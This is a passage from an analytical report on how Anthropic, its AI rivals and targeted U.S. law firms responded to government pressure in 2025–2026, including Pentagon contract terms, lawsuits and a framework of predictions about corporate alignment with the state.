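Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic during the same period. On April 7, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use its new Mythos model to defend important software against hackers. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. NASA and the National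 Security Agency began deploying Mythos around that time, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Mythos. That makes it harder to believe that officials regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur, and Lin took the wider collaboration as evidence against the government. But officials may have decided that the model's hacking abilities were worth some risk, or they may have disagreed with one another. In each case, Anthropic's ability to build better models gave it leverage that an ordinary contractor would lack.

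### The June 2026 shutdown

In June, in a separate dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government used its export licensing power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, and Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight.

The government lifted the order within weeks, and the reported terms (stronger safeguards and early official access to future models) did not affect Anthropic's two restrictions on military use. Anthropic had already voluntarily offered early access to the first Mythos model, so agreeing to it was probably not a major compromise of its principles. The agreement still gives the government more influence. Early access is weaker than the power to block a release, but officials had just shown that they could take a model off the market afterward.

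Anthropic may have come to terms in June partly because the loss was so fast. Most of the harm from the February measures would have come over months as customers left, and Lin blocked those measures after 27 days. In June, Anthropic lost its two newest products almost immediately, in every country, so even a successful lawsuit might have taken too long. The new demands were also easier to accept. The June agreement therefore does not show that the company would have given up its two restrictions under similar pressure.

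### How to classify Anthropic's response

Hedging best describes Anthropic's overall conduct. It let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly everything, kept exchanging draft contracts into March and continued to share its newest models with the government. But it refused to give way on the two remaining restrictions. It never tried to cut off the military's access to AI altogether, since it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

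Anthropic's lawsuits were soft balancing, because the company used the courts and sought support from others. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and some employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act appears earlier, also filed a brief for the company.

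Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin concluded that they were referring to its public criticism. Amodei's essay and interview made the dispute a public issue, which may have put pressure on the Pentagon. But he had written about the same dangers before, and Anthropic's private offers during the negotiations were conciliatory. Anthropic seems to have resisted on two points and cooperated on the rest, rather than set out to oppose the government.

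Anthropic's refusal may have done little to prevent the uses the company objected to. The restrictions were only contractual, and by September most of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The practical effect depends partly on what limits those suppliers kept.

Anthropic's lawsuits support the prediction that companies resist when they can turn to courts and allies, and its quicker agreement in June is consistent with that prediction. The case offers less support for the prediction about further demands, because Anthropic based its refusal on the dangers of the two uses themselves. Anthropic's petition after the September defeat does not contradict the prediction that companies align once the outcome looks settled, since the full court could still reverse the ruling.

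## How other AI companies answered the same Pentagon demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Hegseth's "any lawful use" directive of January 2026 applied to all four. Their responses offer the closest available comparison because the companies faced the same demand from the same government at the same time.

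Only Anthropic refused. By the start of May the other three had opened their models to classified military work on the Pentagon's terms, and Microsoft and Amazon had made similar agreements.

| Company | Agreement for classified networks | Permitted use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported February 23 | "All lawful use" | None made public |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | "All lawful purposes" | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, mostly tied to existing law; OpenAI runs its own safeguards |
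| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but no veto |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Announced May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None made public |

OpenAI published its main clauses, Google's known terms come from leaks, and xAI has disclosed almost nothing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. They include OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but as of September the government had not produced the other companies' equivalent contracts.

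### xAI's early acceptance

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Claude had until then been the only model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal gave xAI an opening in a market that Anthropic had to itself.

xAI did not explain its decision. There is no public evidence that officials threatened it, and the commercial gain was obvious, so this looks like bandwagoning for profit. Musk may also have simply agreed with the Pentagon that a supplier should not set the limits.

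### What OpenAI's contract permits

OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording for less sensitive work. On February 9 it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. Agreement on classified work took longer. On February 23 a source told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", but they reached one four days later, within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

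OpenAI published clauses of its Pentagon agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause does not prohibit this use where no such rule applies, and the Pentagon writes its own policy.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI, because it cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control has no date.

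OpenAI's surveillance clause improved after a public backlash. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that wording would have left the Pentagon free to analyze location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. On March 2 OpenAI announced new language against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

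The new language still covers only intentional surveillance. A former Pentagon official, speaking to The Intercept (2026), called this the "get out of jail free card". An agency that targets foreigners and also collects Americans' messages could say it had not collected those messages intentionally. Yahoo raised a similar objection in 2007. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies.

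OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract's wording. The Pentagon reaches the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests) and can update them. Engineers with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not provide. This restriction makes it harder to use the model for such a weapon but may not prevent it, since a model in a data center could choose the weapon's targets over a network connection.

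Anthropic set two flat prohibitions but had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted weaker prohibitions and kept more power to enforce them. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was that a supplier might interfere with an operation, but a supplier that runs and updates its own safeguards seems better able to interfere than one that has handed over its model. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which suggests that it cared most about who had the formal right to set limits.

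The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also requested a special version with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not show what OpenAI delivered, and OpenAI has said it will not supply models with the guardrails off. The presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get approval before modifying models the military depends on, which may have reduced OpenAI's freedom to update its safeguards.

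### Why OpenAI signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, and some of its conduct supports this. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation, and in early March was still pressing for Anthropic to get those terms. But having a replacement for Claude made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. Altman conceded that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

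OpenAI also stood to gain. Court documents showed that it and other rivals were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government, according to TechSpot. The State Department quickly moved its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). After the switch, the chatbot's information ended at May 2024, an earlier cutoff than before, so the department evidently put speed ahead of quality. In early March the Pentagon began testing rival models with 25 experienced users to choose a successor to Claude, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic*.

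Altman also agreed with much of the Pentagon's position. He told employees they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. He said publicly that he shared Anthropic's two concerns, but he was willing to leave more of the decision to the government.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI acted from fear, because the "much worse outcome" Altman said he wanted to avoid could have included action against the company. But OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, when the danger of refusing was less clear. The prospect of gain and agreement with the Pentagon seem to explain the decision better than fear does. Altman may have sincerely wanted to calm the dispute, but the deal did not calm it.

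Signing had drawbacks for OpenAI too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, later resigned over the agreement. Within days of signing the contract, Altman asked Michael to rework it.

The Pentagon agreed to limits on purchased data that, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Nolan, Anthropic had sought without success. A Pentagon official told Axios that the concession proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms by drawing attention to the issue and giving officials a reason to show flexibility.

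### Google's agreement in April

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks on April 27. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* describes reported contract language saying that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract reportedly does not let Google veto any use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If these reports are right, Google kept less control than OpenAI.

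Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the agreement. A similar protest in 2018 helped end Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, but Fortune (2026) reports that management refused to back down this time.

Like OpenAI, Google seems more likely to have signed for gain and out of agreement than out of fear, though the evidence is thinner for Google. It signed two months after the government blacklisted Anthropic, so fear may have played a part. But the New York Times had reported in February, before the blacklisting, that Google was close to a deal. By late April a court had also blocked most of the measures against Anthropic, which should have made refusing look less dangerous. Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in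 classified projects*, 2026).

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This looks like hedging, because Google declined to build a weapon system itself but gave up the power to stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in one.

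### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI but also sell Claude to their customers, so the designation directly threatened their business. On March 10 Microsoft (2026) asked the California court to pause the designation for existing contracts. It pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. Microsoft had built Claude into products it supplied to the military and would have had to start reviewing and rebuilding them immediately. It also warned that any contract dispute might now lead to a similar designation.

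Microsoft wrote that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where "autonomous machines could ...". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's, because it would still allow a weapon to select and kill people in an existing war. Microsoft also cited OpenAI's agreement as evidence that a compromise was possible.

Seven weeks later the War Department announced agreements with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the startup Reflection. The department said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on any one. Microsoft had opposed the punishment of Anthropic in court and then accepted "lawful operational use" for itself. Hedging describes this well, since Microsoft protected both its relationship with the Pentagon and its ability to sell Claude.

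In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude for work outside the Pentagon. This probably helped Anthropic more than any legal brief, because Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and Anthropic depended on Amazon and Google for computing power and sales. The formal designation was narrower than his announcement, so the three companies could continue without openly defying an order. They also had a financial reason to continue, since they earned revenue from Claude and had invested in Anthropic.

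Amazon's interests did not always match Anthropic's. According to Techdirt, Amazon told the government about the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that led to the June export order. Amazon's report led the government to take Anthropic's newest models off the market, though reporting a security flaw is not necessarily hostile.

### Balancing or buck-passing

The clearest attempt at balancing came from employees. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided," they urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. Almost 400 of the first 450 or so signers worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and the total later approached 900. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft took part in related campaigns. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the signers argued that the government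 was trying to make each company afraid that its rivals would yield, a tactic that could work only if the companies did not know one another's positions.

This is the coordination problem in the earlier model, where each company does better by refusing only if enough others refuse. Companies could learn from the letter what employees thought, but the signers could not commit their employers to anything. xAI had also already signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

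Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argued that the labs still had leverage because so few companies make the most capable models. That was plausible in February, since defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult and it was unclear whether Grok could do so alone. OpenAI and Google could probably have delayed the Pentagon by refusing its terms, though an explicit agreement between competitors to do so might have raised antitrust problems.

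More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacity, hours after it sued. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Their brief and Microsoft's were soft balancing against the designation, not the demand. A company could accept "any lawful use" and still want to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting suppliers, since it might be blacklisted next.

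Anthropic's rivals were partly buck-passing on the designation, since a victory for Anthropic would protect every contractor while Anthropic bore most of the burden of seeking one. On the demand itself, OpenAI, Google and xAI were bandwagoning. They did more than leave the resistance to Anthropic, because they weakened its position by supplying the technology it was withholding. OpenAI did, however, keep some means of resisting particular uses.

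### Who should decide lawful military use

The Pentagon held that it should make national security decisions, within the law, and that a private company should not dictate them. There is a serious democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei or Altman. Limits on weapons and surveillance also involve trade-offs that a company has no special authority to make, such as between the risk of killing civilians and the risk of losing soldiers. And if a supplier can forbid autonomous weapons, it could later forbid helping an ally, so people who like Anthropic's restrictions might object strongly to another company's.

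One objection is that nobody outside the government can check whether a classified use is lawful. Just Security argues that lawfulness depends on changing statutes, secret legal interpretations and executive discretion. Telephone companies had this problem after 2001, when they relied on government letters assuring them that the NSA's program was lawful.

OpenAI's classifiers and cleared engineers may help show what a user asks the model to do, but they are less suited to judging the legal authority behind the request, and secrecy rules would limit what the engineers could tell the public. However, a supplier often cannot verify compliance with a flat ban either. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The difficulty of verification is therefore a stronger argument for oversight by judges and Congress than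 for relying on suppliers.

Another reply is that declining a sale does not override a government. The employees' brief, as described by Tech Digest, argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and chosen another provider. This is mostly convincing, because Anthropic did not try to stop the government from buying elsewhere, and within about two months of the deadline the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. The reply is weaker when only one supplier has a suitable product, and until February Anthropic was the only one on classified networks. Its refusal could then have worked as a temporary veto, but its offer to help with a transition reduced this concern.

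It is also doubtful that either side reliably represented the public. Hegseth issued his directive without a vote in Congress, which Axios reported in April was far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates had proposed specific limits, such as the "five-second rule" from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. The government kept much of its contracts secret, so voters could hardly judge the terms. Anthropic's executives answer to a board and investors, and the company has commercial reasons to cultivate a reputation for safety.

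The democratic argument about who should write the rules is persuasive, but it supports Congress more than a defense secretary acting alone. It also gives the Pentagon good grounds for choosing another supplier, but it does not oblige a company to sell and offers little support for punishing one that declines.

### Whether alignment bought protection

Companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms avoided a supply chain risk designation and gained access to classified work, but this did not protect them from demands from the rest of the government. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had been working with the Pentagon under those terms for months.

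The administration may still have treated OpenAI more gently. It asked OpenAI to limit a release, whereas days earlier it had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. But the two measures concerned different models, so the contrast is weak evidence that cooperating with the Pentagon helped OpenAI.

Resistance did not turn the whole government against Anthropic. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). A company that satisfies one department may still have trouble with another, which makes compliance less useful as protection.

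xAI's quick acceptance supports the prediction that unthreatened rivals align for gain, and OpenAI's and Google's agreements partly support it. The prediction that weak companies align first does poorly, because Google and Microsoft were far richer than Anthropic and still accepted terms that it refused. All of these companies could use the same courts, so access to courts cannot explain why only Anthropic held out.

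## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The demand, the threat and the legal system vary across the cases outside the 2026 dispute. The table includes the company cases and, for comparison, the American law firms that President Trump targeted in 2025. "Replaceable" means the government could get what it wanted from someone else.

| Case | Demand | Threat | Public? | Usable courts? | Allies | Replaceable? | Response | Result |
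|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 2001 | Network access, call records | None known | No | Partly | None | Partly | Cooperated | Immunity from lawsuits |
| Qwest, 2001 | Call records | Hint of lost contracts | No | Partly | None | Partly | Refused | Program ran without it |
| Yahoo in China, 2004 | One user's data | Prison for staff | No | No | None | No | Complied | User imprisoned |
| Google in China, 2006–2010 | Censored search | Blocking, no license | Partly | No | Few | Yes | Complied, then left | Baidu gained |
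| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | Surveillance of accounts | Doubling fines | No | Yes | None | No | Refused, then complied | Lost on appeal |
| VKontakte, 2011–2014 | Blocking groups, activists' data | Police, loss of company | Partly | No | Few | Through new owners | Refused | Founder lost company |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Encryption keys | Fines | No | Yes | None | No | Delayed, complied, closed | Lost on appeal |
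| Yahoo, 2015 | Scanning all incoming email | Court order | No | Yes | None | No | Complied | Press exposed it |
| Apple, 2016 | Software to help unlock a phone | Court order | Yes | Yes | Much of the industry | Yes | Refused | Government withdrew |
| Apple in China, 2018 | Local data storage | Loss of service | Yes | No | None | Yes | Complied | Keys moved to China |
| Apple and Google in Russia, 2021 | Removing a voting app | Fines, prison for staff | Partly | No | Few | No | Complied | App gone during vote |
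| Apple in Britain, 2025 | Access to encrypted data | Legal order | Leaked | Yes | US government, rights groups | No | Withdrew feature, sued | Case pending |
| Apple and ICEBlock, 2025 | Removing an app | None stated | Yes | Yes | Few | No | Complied | App removed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "All lawful uses" | Blacklisting | Yes | Yes | Many | Within months | Refused, sued | Split rulings |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Cutting off foreign nationals | Export controls | Yes | Perhaps too slow | None known | Not relevant | Complied | Order lifted |
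| OpenAI, Google and xAI, 2026 | "Any lawful use" | None stated | Yes | Yes | Some employees | Yes | Accepted | Classified work |
| Nine law firms, 2025 | Free legal work | Punitive orders | Yes | Yes | Available | Yes | Settled | $940 million promised |
| Four law firms, 2025 | Much the same | Punitive orders | Yes | Yes | Over 500 firms | Yes | Sued | Won, appeal pending |

Some entries are judgment calls. Lavabit had access to a court, for example, but its owner first appeared there without a lawyer.

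### The law firms targeted in 2025

In the spring of 2025 Trump issued a series of executive orders against large law firms. *Lawyers, the Rule of Law, and the Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (Green and Wald, 2026) describes the orders as largely retaliation for the firms' choice of clients and causes. The orders sought to take away lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts. Of the five firms targeted, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, while Paul Weiss made a deal with the White House on March 20 and promised $40 million in free legal work.

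The legal writer David Lat points out in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability* that eight more firms then settled before any order had named them. Together they promised $900 million, an average of about $112 million each, which is nearly three times what Paul Weiss had offered. It is unclear exactly what they agreed to. Brody and Rulli (2026) write that the terms were apparently never written down, and that Trump's descriptions of them sometimes differ from the firms'.

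All four firms that sued won in district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government appealed. In early March 2026 it told the appeals court it was dropping the cases, then reversed itself within 24 hours, and the court let it continue two weeks later, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. At the May 14 hearing, the judges questioned whether the orders were a defensible use of the president's authority over security clearances, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reported. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December.

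There seems to be no statistical study of why some firms sued and others settled. In *Scrappy or Strategic?*, the law professor Nancy Rapoport uses informal game theory and concludes that Paul Weiss's decision to settle was predictable from the structure and values of large firms. She argues that the firms that followed had assumed a united front was "a pipe dream". An industry observer quoted in Above the Law's *When It Comes To Executive Orders, Did Practice ‘Pedigree’ Have An Impact* (2025) gave a simpler explanation, that "firms that do deals for a living do a deal". Paul Weiss and Skadden, which both settled, are known for their work on mergers.

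Lawyers did leave the settling firms faster. In *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*, Lat reports headcount changes from March to early September 2025. The nine settling firms lost an average of 4.9% of their American lawyers. The average loss was 2.8% for a group made up of the four firms that sued and Covington & Burling, which Trump had targeted with a memorandum but which neither sued nor settled. The 100 largest firms as a whole lost 1.7%. Some firms departed sharply from this pattern. Milbank settled and grew by 5%, while Perkins Coie sued and shrank by 8%. Lat warns against assuming that the deals caused the departures. A&O Shearman, which had one of the largest declines, had announced cuts to its partnership the year before.

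Paul Weiss probably suffered most. More than 260 lawyers left in the year after its deal with Trump, 70% more than in the year before (Strom, 2026, *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*).

At least 11 large companies were also moving work away from firms that had settled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Best Law Firms' *Trump’s Campaign Against Big Law Isn’t Over*, which nonetheless describes the effect on business as muted. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block, the ABA Journal reported. In a BTI Consulting survey of more than 350 corporate lawyers, a quarter preferred firms that had challenged the orders. Profits per partner rose in 2025 at all four firms that sued, according to a 2026 Bloomberg Government opinion column, *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing*. But all four won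 quickly, and nobody knows what would have happened to a firm that sued and lost.

### How the five predictions fare

The first prediction was that weak companies align more than strong ones do. The cases do not support it if weakness means small size. Lavabit refused and AT&T cooperated, but the two are hard to compare because Lavabit faced a court order for its keys and AT&T an informal request. Qwest, a better match for AT&T, refused a similar request in the same period despite being smaller and in financial trouble. In 2026, Google and Microsoft accepted terms that the much smaller Anthropic rejected.

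Walt expected weak states to give in partly because they cannot affect the outcome. A small company can affect it if, like Lavabit, it alone holds what the government wants. It may also have less to lose. A large company usually has more contracts, licenses and foreign sales that officials can threaten, so it can be quite vulnerable despite its wealth.

The law firms are only weak evidence that small organizations resist more. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, and only eight of them were among the 100 largest, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Over 500 Law Firms Challenge Trump’s Attack on the Rule of Law* (2025). But America has far more small firms than large ones, so most signers of almost any brief would be small. Size made little difference among the 200 largest firms, since the center lists only six signers in the second hundred.

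A firm's dependence on the government predicts whether it sides with the government somewhat better than its size does. This pattern fits Apple in China and perhaps the law firms that negotiate mergers, whose clients often need federal approval. Anthropic is the main exception, since it expected to lose billions of dollars and still refused.

The second prediction, that companies resist more where they have courts or allies, fits the cases best. Good courts seem to make lasting resistance possible but not likely. In the five cases without usable courts, only Pavel Durov of VKontakte kept refusing, and he lost his company. Google complied for four years and then left. In the ten cases with usable courts, six companies or groups of firms fought in court. The other four did not, including the group of nine law firms. A judge had already blocked the penalties against Perkins Coie (Deseret News,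 2025) when Paul Weiss settled.

Paul Weiss's reasoning for settling helps explain why. Its chair, quoted by Lawfare, wrote that the order "would destroy the firm, even if we ultimately prevailed". Rival firms were already trying to take its clients, according to *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms* (2025). Winning in court could not force nervous clients to stay. In the earlier model, the company suffers the punishment *L* only if the courts uphold it. Here, some of the damage would have occurred either way, so a company's chance of winning matters less to its decision.

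Firms that sued got support from allies, but most of it came after they had committed themselves, so a company deciding whether to refuse has to guess how much help it will get.

The third prediction was that companies align once the outcome looks settled. Yahoo and Lavabit both did. This is weak evidence, because a company that has lost in court and faces mounting fines has little choice. Yahoo's decision in 2015 is more informative. It gave in to a new and broader order without a fight because its executives expected to lose. Anthropic's case is still open, so it does not yet test the prediction.

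The law firms that settled are a poor fit for bandwagoning. They settled while the outcome was open, and the early signs favored the firms that sued. If the firms that settled were trying to join the winner, they misjudged who was winning in court, though they may have been right about how their clients would react.

Apple's resistance in 2016 and Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 are two good cases for the prediction that companies resist when concessions invite further demands. The evidence in both comes largely from the companies' own explanations, and a company has reason to describe a demand as the first of many. The Google case is also weaker because the company was willing to return to censored search a few years later.

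The law firms settled even though they had good reason to expect more demands, because an unwritten agreement leaves the stronger party free to reinterpret it. A lobbyist confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Lobbyist Defends Big Law White House Deals as ‘Smart’* that Kirkland & Ellis later worked on trade deals for the government. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine settling firms for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, the Trump lawyer who negotiated the deals. Some of the firms feared that opposing the subpoenas would bring a new executive order, according to a New York Times report quoted by Masnick (2026) in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*.

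The four firms that sued received the same subpoenas as the firms that settled, so settling did not cause this demand, but it did leave the settling firms less able to resist it. The reasoning behind the prediction therefore seems sound as advice, but many companies do not follow it. They may care more about surviving the next few months than about a demand that might come in a year.

xAI's early agreement with the Pentagon is the clearest support for the fifth prediction, that unthreatened rivals align for gain. Google's secret work on a censored search app and the two telephone carriers that volunteered help in 2001 are similar, though the carriers may have acted from patriotism. OpenAI and Google fit less neatly because they signed their classified agreements after seeing the government threaten or punish Anthropic.

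The eight law firms that settled without an order against them were almost certainly capitulating in advance, since they made concessions in their deals and had watched Trump punish their competitors. Counting only formal orders would miss the threat they faced. The rival firms that pursued Paul Weiss's clients come closer to bandwagoning for profit, although their reward came from clients and not from the government.

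### Rival explanations

Legal requirements explain why Yahoo and Lavabit gave in when they did, but not every company's choice. AT&T and Qwest were subject to the same law and responded differently. Apple removed ICEBlock without a court order, and no law obliged OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms or Anthropic to reject them. Duties without a penalty seem especially weak. Green and Wald argue that lawyers have a collective obligation to defend the rule of law, but that it is abstract and unenforceable, and that large law firms found the value of good relations with the executive branch more tangible.

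Commercial interest explains more, but it can be used to explain either compliance or resistance. A skeptic could have attributed a decision by Anthropic to sign to the contract, and can attribute its refusal to its reputation for safety. A fair test needs a case without a commercial motive. Yahoo's 2007 challenge is the closest, because Yahoo fought in secret and appealed even after it had legal cover. Reputation with customers therefore cannot be the whole explanation for resistance.

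Executives' convictions are hard to measure, and the available evidence on politics gives little reason to think they explain how companies responded. In 2018, Paul Weiss's chairman rallied more than 30 law firm leaders to help reunite immigrant families that the first Trump administration had separated. People at the firm gave $1.59 million to federal Democratic candidates in the 2024 cycle and about $219,000 to Republicans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Connections Give Edge to Big Law Firms Seeking Influence*. Paul Weiss was still the first firm to settle. Large law firms generally lean left, so political sympathies do little to distinguish the firms that settled from those that didn't.

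A leader's convictions more visibly affect a company's response when the leader also controls the company. Ladar Levison could close Lavabit because he owned it outright, while Durov's stake in VKontakte was small enough that the state could bypass him. At Qwest, however, the refusal to supply call records outlasted the chief executive who first made it, so it looks more like legal caution than one man's principles.

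Yahoo and Apple were not more loyal to their own government than to foreign ones. Yahoo cooperated with the Chinese police but fought secret American directives, and Apple resisted both the American government in 2016 and the British government in 2025. But all the companies in the table except VKontakte are American, so the cases cannot show how a European or Asian company would respond.

The two Yahoo cases rule out an explanation based only on the company's character. They cannot show whether China's lack of independent courts or the danger to local staff mattered more, because nearly every case, including Google's and Apple's in Russia, has both conditions or neither. Separating the two would require a case where officials threatened to jail employees in a country with independent courts, and none of these cases fits that description.

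The 2026 comparison has the same difficulty, because Anthropic differed from its rivals in several ways at once. All the companies faced the same demand from the same government and had the same court system, so none of these explains why only Anthropic refused. But Anthropic's founders had strong views about the two uses, the company had already written the restrictions into its policy, and until February its model was the only one on classified networks.

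### Unseen compliance

Because refusals become public more often than compliance does, the known cases can give a badly distorted picture. Let *r* be the share of companies that refuse, *a* the chance that a refusal becomes public and *b* the chance that compliance does. The share of refusals among the known cases is then

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

If 10% of companies refuse, but the public learns of 90% of the refusals and 10% of the cases where companies comply, half of the known cases will be refusals. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

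The law firms are a rare case in which unannounced compliance is partly visible. Most large firms neither sued nor settled, so a count of lawsuits and deals would miss them, but court records show who represents the people challenging the government. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* (2025) cites Washington Post figures showing that large firms represented plaintiffs in about 75% of the cases against Trump's executive orders in the first months of his first term, and in 15% in the comparable period of 2025. Strom reports that a lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that its usual partners among the large firms had stopped taking new matters "due to messaging from the White House".

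Some firms stayed away for reasons other than fear, since the policies and the clients had also changed since 2017. But a fall that large suggests that the silent firms mattered more than the 13 that publicly chose a side. There is no equivalent public record of the demands that technology companies quietly accept.

Unseen compliance most weakens the verdicts about small companies, because a small email provider that handed over its keys would probably attract no attention. Lavabit disproves the idea that weak companies always give in, but it is little evidence of how often they do. The second prediction has a similar problem, since the compliance that secrecy should encourage is also the hardest to find. Comparisons within a single episode are safer, because we know how Anthropic's main rivals and the five law firms that received executive orders responded, whether they refused or accepted.

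Most of these companies are in the table only because a government pressed them, which adds another bias, the one Schweller identified in Walt's work. The cases are also few and overlapping. Apple, Google and Yahoo appear in 10 of the 16 company rows, and earlier cases influenced later ones, as Yahoo's defeat in 2008 probably influenced its decision in 2015. One more well-documented refusal or surrender could change several of these verdicts.

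## What keeps a costly safety commitment in place

In the week of February 24, 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use but gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Google and OpenAI had already dropped military limits of their own. A company gives up little when it first makes a safety commitment, but keeping it becomes harder when a customer, a rival or a government makes breaking it attractive.

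### How a promise becomes credible

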